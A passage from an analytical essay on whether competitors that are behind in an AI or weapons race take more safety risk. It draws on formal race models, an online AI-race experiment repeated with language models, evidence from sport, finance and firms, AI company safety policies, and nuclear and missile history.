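These models of restraint leave out the follower's own accidents. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes them in a model of two countries developing advanced AI. The follower starts six months behind, always develops at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. It gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, a figure based on a published scenario rather than measurement.

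In Gan's model, the leader's restraint can reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe, depending on its timing. If the leader pauses for the first 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, and the follower has only just caught up when the pause ends. Gan also tests a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule that makes researchers use an older AI model. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up and have a powerful technology but less knowledge of how to control it.

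The leader gains more time if it guards its ideas better. Halving the rate at which they spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. The follower makes no decisions in this model, so the results show how a leader should treat a follower that races regardless, but they are not evidence about whether a real one would.

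### Where each model puts the danger

| Model | What counts as winning | Can the side behind quit? | Whose technology can cause a disaster, and who suffers | Where risk peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Deploying successfully first | No, but it can wait for nothing | Either side's; both suffer | Just behind, if enmity and low-tech performance are high; otherwise level |
| Liu | A breakthrough while in front | Yes | Nobody's; the only risk is to progress | The follower gambles at every gap until it quits |
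| Roussel and colleagues | Finishing first, with some luck | No | The winner's; both suffer | Level or nearly level |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No finish; profits grow with a firm's lead | No, but it can pause | The leader's; both suffer | No single peak; at middling hazard, a large lead discourages the leader from slowing |
| *Racing to Ruin* | No finish; profits grow with a firm's lead | Yes, and it keeps its profits | The leader's; both suffer | Level |
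| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Reaching AI better than top human experts first | No | Either side's; both suffer | When the leader slows late and the follower draws alongside |

In models where a small advantage decides the outcome, states take the most risk when they are level. In the scoring race of Armstrong and colleagues, either of two level sides can win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, and there is no later round in which caution might help. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, most deployments achieve nothing, so a level state that waits has time to learn and an even chance of mastering the technology first. A state that is behind has much worse prospects if it waits. Catching up reduces the risk it takes, both because waiting becomes more worthwhile and because it has a safer version to deploy, with a 1% risk instead of 11%. If catching up gave the state more power but no more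 understanding, the second reason would no longer apply.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Suppose that deployment carries a 15% chance of disaster whoever does it, and that if one side holds back the other will go ahead. Holding back then doesn't protect a state from disaster, and it gives the rival the prize in the other 85% of cases. The expected harm from disaster is the same whether a state deploys or holds back, so a bigger disaster doesn't deter either side.

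The argument is sound if the rival is certain to deploy and would be just as dangerous. The second condition usually fails for a laggard. With the figures from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that goes first runs an 11% risk, whereas the leader's safer version carries only 1%. The expected harm from disaster then depends on who deploys, and a laggard that fears disaster enough will let the leader go first. Tan also contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from disaster would exceed the gain from moving first.

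The models agree more about states far behind than the table suggests. Such a state waits in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and quits in Liu's model. In Roussel and colleagues' model it races, but has so little chance of winning that it adds almost nothing to the danger. So a state far behind is unlikely to cause a shared disaster through its own programme unless a losing programme can go badly wrong and its government doesn't mind the risk. A state just behind is harder to judge. It could be the most dangerous competitor, or it could give the leader a reason to slow down by closing in.

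### What one would have to measure

To place a real state in these models, an analyst would need estimates of at least the following:

- The chance that the best technology the laggard could deploy today would win, and the chance that it would cause a disaster. A laggard with no other hope gambles when enmity exceeds the chance of disaster divided by the sum of the two chances. At 11% and 3%, that is 0.79.
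- How much safer the laggard would be if it caught up. This depends on whether it would also learn what the leader knows about safety.
- How its government, or its ruler, ranks defeat against disaster. What matters is their belief, even if it is wrong.
- The time it would need to catch a leader that stopped. This can differ greatly from the time by which it trails. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months if it relies mostly on the leader's ideas, because that flow dries up as the gap closes. If it has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research, it needs only 4.4 months.
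- What it costs to stay in the race, compared with how much better winning would be than losing.
- Whether a programme that is losing, or a deployment that fails, can harm other countries.
- How quickly each side would notice that the other had slowed down, stopped or secretly moved ahead.
- How much safety a month of safety research buys. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, points out that nobody has measured this.

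Small errors in some of these estimates would greatly change the predicted risk. In the example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the chance of disaster from a gap rises from about 7% at an enmity of 0.75 to 41% at 0.85. Observers might be able to tell that a government dreads defeat, but they can't measure its enmity to the nearest tenth.

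## Whether people and organisations that are behind take more risk

In experiments, sport and business, researchers can see how far behind a competitor is and what it does next, without estimating how hostile it is to its rivals. Competitors just behind the leaders often take more risk in these settings. But the effect is usually modest, some studies find the opposite, and competitors rarely lose much when a risk goes badly.

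### A two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

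At the end of the race, a winner who had always played Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had sometimes played Safe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time in the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later.

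The finding in the paper's title therefore comes from an exploratory analysis, run after the researchers' predictions failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. The effect of being behind depends on what both players did in the previous round. For each step a player is behind, their odds of choosing Unsafe are multiplied by the number in the table, which is calculated from the paper's coefficients. Being behind goes with more risk if the number is above 1 and less risk if it is below 1.

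| Previous round | Allowing for the player's first choice in the race | Not allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both played Unsafe | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row is the main evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely. Its coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and −0.238 (p = 0.113) in the other, so only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only barely. The effect is fairly small. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind.

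The relationship reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. The term responsible for the reversal, 0.466, is statistically stronger (p = 0.011) than the effect in the first row. Players chose Unsafe in most rounds, so only a minority of decisions can have followed a round in which both played Safe. If one ignores the previous round's moves and estimates a single effect of position, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

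That average may hide a real effect, though. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the players in front include many who would have chosen Unsafe anyway. The effect in the first row is stronger after adjusting for a player's first choice, a rough measure of their tendency to choose Unsafe. An experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than whether the player was ahead or behind. When the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised that player's chance of choosing Unsafe next, for example from 50% to 65%. Players seem to have responded more to a rival's risk-taking than to its lead.

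The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. For a player who is sure to win, each Unsafe move gains 1.4 units immediately but adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 units, an average loss of about 7 units. A player who is sure to lose gets the 1.4 units at no risk. Because of this limited liability, a player who had given up on winning and just wanted the extra money would look the same in the data as one who was gambling to catch up.

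### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both experimenters, repeated the race with AI language models as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they first reanalysed the human data and got almost exactly the same coefficients. They also used a different statistical method to find what best predicted people's choices. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%.

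In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, the effect of position depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not describe the company's attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal happened because frequent Unsafe moves had put those players in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

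Describing the executive as a risk-taker had a much larger effect than position in the race. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model may also fail to identify that it is behind. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models as stand-ins for governments in simulated races, and they add little to the evidence about how people behave when they are behind.

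### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

Weightlifting gives a clearer measure of risk, because athletes must announce each weight before they try to lift it. A heavier weight earns a higher score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Rankings change a lot during a competition, so the paper can compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks on the same day. This comes closer than the AI race experiment to testing whether a competitor would take less risk if it caught up.

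Weightlifters took more risk as their rank fell from first to sixth, and then less as it fell further. In sixth place, a lifter chose a weight at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below 17th place, lifters took about as much risk as the leader. The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, where moving up a place would win the gold medal, and between third and fourth, where it would win a medal.

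One would expect this pattern if competitors gamble when doing so might win them something. An athlete in sixth place can still reach the medals with one very good lift, while one in 20th probably can't. The near and distant laggards in the original worked example differed in the same way.

However, an athlete who fails a lift keeps what they have already achieved and loses only the chance to have made a smaller improvement, because the score counts the best successful lift of each type. The study can't show whether the athletes in sixth place would have been as bold if a failed lift had disqualified them.

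Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes performed worse when leading. An athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift the same weight when in sixth place than when in first. They attribute this to pressure. If the staff of a leading AI or weapons programme respond to pressure in the same way, the programme could become more accident-prone without anyone choosing to take more risk.

### Fund managers in the second half of the year

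Fund managers take risks with other people's money, so they resemble rulers more closely than athletes do. Investors put most of their new money into the funds that did best over the year, but they don't withdraw much from those that did badly. Bonuses work similarly. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in strategy+business, describes a typical scheme in which managers in the top quarter get a bonus equal to their salary, those in the next quarter get half as much, and those in the bottom half get nothing. A manager in the bottom half in June therefore has no bonus to lose by taking a bigger gamble.

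Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind in the middle of the year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were ahead. For some years this was among the best-known evidence that competitors who are behind take more risk.

The result has not held up well. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) measured volatility with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse concluded that correlations between returns on neighbouring days had distorted the monthly estimates.

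Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily data from 1999 to 2022 and found that funds at both ends of the ranking became more cautious. Compared with funds in the middle, the leaders cut their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points and the funds at the bottom cut theirs by 0.337. Because the leaders made the larger cut, comparing only the two ends could wrongly suggest that falling behind made funds take more risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers at the bottom were afraid a large loss could get them fired.

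In their theory, whether a leader avoids risk depends on the size of its lead and the number of rivals. Suppose every rival takes full risk, which adds a random return with a standard deviation of 1, and the leader can either do the same or take no risk.

| Leader's lead | Number of rivals level with each other | Leader's chance of winning with no risk | With full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 58% | 56% |
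| 0.2 | 2 | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 63% |

A leader with one rival does better by protecting its lead, but a second rival makes it more likely that at least one will get lucky and overtake, so a leader with a small lead should gamble too. The funds furthest ahead cut their risk most, which supports the prediction about the size of the lead. If the theory applies to AI, where several companies are close together, a company with a narrow lead would have a reason to gamble, as would the companies chasing it.

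Hedge funds seem to behave differently again. According to *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024), funds that are behind at mid-year raise their volatility most, but the best performers raise theirs too. The professional investors who take the most risk can therefore be in the middle or at either end of the ranking, depending on the kind of fund and how its managers are rewarded.

### Firms close to bankruptcy

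The earlier bank example implies that a company near bankruptcy should gamble. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, looked for this behaviour in 184 oil and gas companies. Such companies can drill where they already know there is oil, or they can explore. In his sample, 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of other wells, so the share of investment spent on exploration is a good measure of how much risk a company was taking.

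Companies took less risk as they got into trouble. When their debts were in the top quarter of the sample, the share they spent on exploration was about 22% lower, and it also fell in the years before bankruptcy. Struggling companies might have differed from healthy ones in other ways, so Gilje also studied the falls in commodity prices in 1998 and 2008, which suddenly made debts heavier. The companies hit hardest cut exploration compared with the others.

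Lenders seem to have prevented the gamble. The cuts were largest at companies whose bank loans came with strict financial conditions. A company that broke those conditions would have had to answer to its bank, even though the banks had not forbidden exploration. Companies also had reason to protect their reputation with lenders, since they would need to borrow again.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) examines American industrial firms after hurricanes, which damage some firms' finances and spare others. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier lines of business with poor prospects, which made them more likely to fail over the following ten years. Highly distressed firms did not make such moves, because they had broken their loan conditions and their creditors had gained influence over them.

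The firms that took the most risk were therefore in moderate trouble, just as the weightlifters who took the most risk were moderately far behind. Those in the worst position took less risk for different reasons. The lowest-ranked athletes had little to gain by gambling, whereas the most distressed firms may have had a lot to gain, but someone else could stop them.

Chen and Duchin list several studies on each side of the question and call the evidence mixed. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in who controls the firms studied. It is more useful to know whether the people who would bear the losses can see what a firm is doing and intervene than to test whether troubled firms in general take more risk.

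### AI companies that watch their rivals

Two leading AI companies have linked their safety rules to what competitors do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs. In April 2025, it added a clause saying it might adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI has since said the framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

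Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in February 2026, when it dropped a policy commitment to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

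Both companies are among the leaders in AI, so their policies are weak evidence about laggards. The policies better fit the race models' result that a leader accepts more risk because a rival is close. They also resemble the result of the two-player experiment, in which a rival's Unsafe move predicted a player's next choice better than position did. OpenAI's clause applies whether the company is ahead or behind. But the companies are describing their own motives, and competition is a convenient reason to give for dropping a burdensome promise.

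Basing a safety policy on what rivals do does not necessarily make a race more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in a theoretical version of their game: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move, and starting Unsafe and then copying. When the maximum risk was 90%, starting Safe and then copying did best. At 60%, starting Unsafe and then copying did better. Two companies that both start with strong safeguards and copy each other could keep them indefinitely, but one lapse, or even a false report of one, could end the arrangement. OpenAI's promise to verify the facts before adjusting its rules would help guard against a false report.

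It is harder to tell whether being behind makes AI companies publish less about their safety testing. A company can test a model carefully and publish little. Companies that are behind also differ from the leaders in other ways. They are often newer or smaller, their models may be less capable and so need fewer tests, and some, such as the Chinese companies, work under different laws. To separate the effect of being behind from these differences, researchers would have to follow the same company as its position changed, as Genakos and Pagliero did with athletes.

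### What carries over to states

The weightlifters' risk-taking depended on how prizes were spaced, and they took noticeably more risk when they were just below a medal. The same may be true of states if a technology has similar thresholds, such as the first weapon that works well enough to deter an attack. A state just short of a threshold should then be more tempted to accept safety risks than a state far from the next one, even if it is not close to overtaking the leader.

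The consequences of failure in these studies carry over to states much less well. None includes an accident that harms everyone, and in the AI race experiment a setback never harms the loser. Changing that rule might not be enough to make the loser careful. The loser kept only the small payments from each round, worth about a tenth of the winner's earnings, so enmity in the game was roughly 0.9. Suppose the loser's Unsafe moves could wipe out both players' earnings in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%. For a player sure to lose with about 10 units, each Unsafe move would then cost about 0.7 units on average and still bring in 1.4. If losers also received half the prize, the same move would cost about 4 units, and they would have good reason to play Safe. An experiment that varied both the loser's share and who suffers from a setback would be a much better test of the theory that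 applies to states.

States also have no equivalent of a firm's creditors. A bank can call in a loan when a company breaks its conditions, but usually nobody outside a government can inspect its secret programme and stop it. The finding that distressed firms cut their risk is therefore weak evidence that states would do the same. The gambling by moderately distressed firms may be a better guide. An ally that supplies money or equipment could have some of a bank's influence if it knew what the programme was doing and was willing to withdraw support.

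How much risk people in a government programme take when they are behind depends largely on which failures the government punishes. Fund managers at the bottom of the ranking may have become cautious because a large loss could end their careers. The men who ran the Soviet reactor in 1949 were also behind, but they had reason to fear punishment for being late, and that fear encourages haste. The way a trailing programme has dealt with past accidents and missed deadlines is a better guide to how it will treat safety than its position in the race.

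Players in the experiment also saw every move their rival made and exactly how far ahead or behind they were. Governments rarely know either, especially when the rival's programme is secret. If they respond to a rival's corner-cutting as strongly as the players did, they may be reacting to a rumour or a mistaken intelligence report. Showing a rival that one is taking precautions could then matter more than closing the gap, but only if the rival can check.

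## What states did with dangerous weapons when they were behind or thought they were

Several governments have believed they were behind in an arms race when they were ahead. If fear of losing makes a state careless, it should do so even when the fear is unfounded, and the state should become more careful once it learns that it is ahead.

### The race against a German bomb

A German chemist discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had fled Hitler. They assumed Germany was ahead. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, assumed the same when it became a large industrial effort in 1942. But according to *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against such an effort in June of that year. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms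 industry needed the materials and workers.

The German physicists were wrong about the race too. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten of them heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, while they were held in an English manor house. They had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, so they felt no pressure to catch up, while the Allies hurried despite being ahead.

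The United States responded mainly by spending more money. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that it spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of its atomic bomb project as in the first three. It developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel and finished them within three days of each other. Race models with fixed budgets leave out the option of catching up by spending more.

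The Allies also tried to slow Germany down. In 1943, commandos blew up equipment at the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German reactors, and American bombers attacked the plant later that year. This is a better precedent than Stuxnet for the claim that states that are behind turn to sabotage, because the attackers thought their target was ahead. However, the Allies were already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting one.

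At least one decision traded safety for speed. In late 1942, a labour dispute delayed the building outside Chicago that was to house the first nuclear reactor. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, thought Germany was ahead. Instead of waiting, he let Enrico Fermi's team build the reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. He did not ask the university's president, who he thought would have to refuse. The team had control rods and other safeguards, and nothing went wrong, but Compton knowingly accepted more risk than if he had waited for the safer site.

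### Whether fear of Germany explains the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any risk of this.

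Taken literally, that is a very low level of enmity. Suppose the bomb raised the Allies' chance of winning the race by 50 percentage points. By the rule from the original worked example, someone who refused to accept even a 1% chance of disaster in return would have an enmity below 0.02. That would be remarkably low in a war against Hitler, and it suggests that people who hate a rival may still treat human extinction as far worse than any other loss.

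Accounts differ on how much doubt remained about a runaway reaction when the United States set off the first atomic bomb at the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and others stayed worried until after the test, and treat the decision to go ahead as a case of putting performance before safety. Ord reports that further calculations in 1942 convinced Teller and the rest of the group that such a reaction was impossible. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also says that the physicists knew this before the test, and that Fermi was joking when he took bets on the end of the world.

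If the calculations had settled the matter, the remaining risk was that they were wrong. Ord thinks this risk was too high, because secrecy ruled out outside review and the scientists wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where American scientists predicted a 5-megaton explosion and got one three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form. The blog post *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* replies that checking at all during a war was admirably careful.

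Both points are fair, but neither connects the risk to being behind. The scientists did the checking in 1942, when they most feared a German lead, and the Castle Bravo mistake came after the United States had led the world in nuclear weapons for nine years.

By the time of the Trinity test, the Americans also knew they were not behind. In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, notes in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that this was eight months before the test. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Japan had no programme that could compete.

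Work on the atomic bomb went on at full speed because its purpose had changed. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill already agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, according to a note published by Atomic Archive as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in *The Race for the Bomb* by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual shift from deterring Germany to striking first. According to the museum, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, later said that its military head, General Leslie Groves, had remarked in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union.

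According to the CERN Courier, few of the Manhattan Project's staff asked whether they should continue. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, and *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

Diplomacy also hurried the test. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked, so the team went ahead in unsettled weather that made the fallout harder to predict. Los Alamos was still not careful once the United States had the bomb and no other country was within three years of one. Two of the laboratory's physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, accidentally received fatal doses of radiation in August 1945 and May 1946 while bringing plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand.

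### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials came to fear a "missile gap" that would let the Soviet Union destroy most American bombers on the ground.

The table shows successive American estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready to launch in mid-1961. The 1960 figures come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figure comes from a later memo that the US State Department published. The last row is from the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

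| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

The United States had been ahead all along. It had about 40 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union probably had four. *Are you really in a race?* repeats the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the revised US estimate gave the Soviet figure as four, but the estimate's published conclusions give 10–25, which is still fewer than the United States had.

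The Air Force, which would operate most of any new American missiles, gave the highest estimate of Soviet missile numbers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. A government can therefore believe it is behind partly because of what its officials want to build. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the scare, but that the reaction of officials and the public to Soviet successes caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the successes were real.

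Most of the American build-up came after the United States learned that it was not behind. It went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to over 1,000 in 1965, so fear of being behind can explain the start of the programme much better than its final size. Building a large arsenal also doesn't necessarily mean neglecting safety. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which made up most of the new force, was quicker to launch and safer to handle than the liquid-fuelled missiles it replaced.

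Bombers provide better evidence about accidents. The US Air Force began keeping some in the air with nuclear weapons on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. The United States knowingly accepted a higher risk of accidents when it thought it was becoming vulnerable, but it continued the flights for more than six years after learning that it was well ahead. It ended them only in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium.

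The Soviet Union, which really was behind, mostly bluffed and waited. It deployed only a handful of its clumsy first ICBM while it developed a better one, the R-16. But it sometimes rushed. In October 1960, an R-16 exploded on its launch pad while crews were hurrying to repair it with the fuel on board. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin and scores of others. Weapons and Warfare calls it the worst disaster in the history of rocketry.

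*Are you really in a race?* lists two other mistaken races. In the mid-1950s the United States feared the Soviet bomber fleet and built up its own to over 2,500 aircraft. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 of the bombers that had caused the fear. The Soviet government later ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Anthrax leaked from that programme in 1979 and killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk.

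The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the corner-cutting view better than any of the other mistaken races, because the technology could have caused a shared disaster and the supposed leader, the United States, had given it up. President Nixon could end the American programme in 1969 because the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had them too, so its decision to pursue biological weapons is hard to explain as desperation.

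### Four cases chosen to fit a model

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with four historical cases, sorted by the size of the gap between the laggard and a capable leader and by whether capabilities were public or private. The last column of the table summarizes the main point of each case.

| Case | Gap | Capabilities | Risk taken, according to the paper | What the case concerns |
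|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African bomb | Small | Private | Low | Whether a secret programme set off a race |
| ICBM race | Large | Private | High | How many missiles the United States built |
| Space race | Small | Public | High | How fast the United States launched a satellite |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Large | Public | Low | Whether states tried to get the bomb at all |

Secrecy may lead a state that is far behind to stay in a race it would otherwise give up. But it should make a state that is only slightly behind race less hard, since states in the model race hardest when they can see that they are close.

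President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the United States was behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. By contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see that they would never catch up with the nuclear powers. They accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

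Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. With only one case in each cell, a single counterexample would break the pattern. None of the four cases measures accident risk. In the failed satellite launch of December 1957, the rocket exploded on its pad, which embarrassed the United States but endangered nobody abroad.

Some of the cases could also go in a different cell. The ICBM race is classed as private, but the Air Force thought it knew Soviet capabilities and believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. That belief put the US in much the same position as a state that can see a large gap, and according to the table such a state should give up. South Africa is in the "small gap" row even though it was decades behind the superpowers, and its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to race against.

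A model in which no state can leave the race cannot explain why Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the nuclear arms race. Models in which states far behind quit can explain it, but so can the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections and the threat of sanctions. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention North Korea as an exception and attribute it to high enmity, but they have no separate measure of enmity that would have identified North Korea in advance.

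They also use the early Manhattan Project to support their claim that states take less risk when nobody knows which approach will work. Physicists went on publishing their work on fission in 1939 and 1940, and became secretive as success looked more likely. But publishing helped other countries, including Germany, towards a bomb, so it shows that the physicists were not yet racing, but not that they were careful.

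### The dispute over new nuclear states

The countries that acquired nuclear weapons after the United States were all behind when they did so, and most were also poorer. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued over whether such states handle the weapons less safely.

Kenneth Waltz, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), argued that new nuclear states would be careful. He reasoned that a weak state knows a nuclear accident or a rash threat could lead to its destruction, and that it has few enough weapons to guard them closely. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a 1995 book, replied that organisations, not states, look after weapons. Armed forces have their own routines and interests, hide their mistakes, and may prefer a weapon that is ready to one that is safe. New nuclear states often have strong armies and weak civilian control, and they may lack the money for safety devices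 or a place to test them. Sagan cited United Nations inspectors who found in the 1990s that Iraq's planned bomb was so unstable that a rifle bullet might have set it off.

Peter Feaver described a trade-off between "always" and "never". A government wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise, but measures that help with one often hurt the other. A state that fears losing its few weapons in a surprise attack has a strong reason to favour "always", by keeping them assembled and letting local commanders use them. Jordan Seng disagreed, arguing in *Less Is More* (1997) that a small nuclear state can protect its weapons by hiding them and so doesn't need to be able to launch them within minutes. It can limit control to a few people and do without the complicated alert systems that caused many of the superpowers' near-accidents.

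South Africa behaved much as Seng would expect. It secretly built six bombs, kept the two halves of each in separate vaults, and later dismantled them. But it faced no nuclear-armed neighbour, so it seldom had to choose between keeping the bombs ready to use and preventing accidental or unauthorised use.

Pakistan is a harder test, because it is weaker than India in conventional forces and the two countries have fought since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In peacetime it is thought to store warheads apart from its missiles, under a dedicated military body. This supports Seng's argument. But A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2011 Pakistan also tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended to stop an Indian invasion. The army would have to move it close to the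 fighting, where it would be harder to control.

The United States had made a similar choice when it was well ahead in nuclear weapons but expected to be outnumbered on the ground. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. For both the United States and Pakistan, the relevant weakness was in conventional forces, and nobody could have predicted their choices from their positions in the nuclear race.

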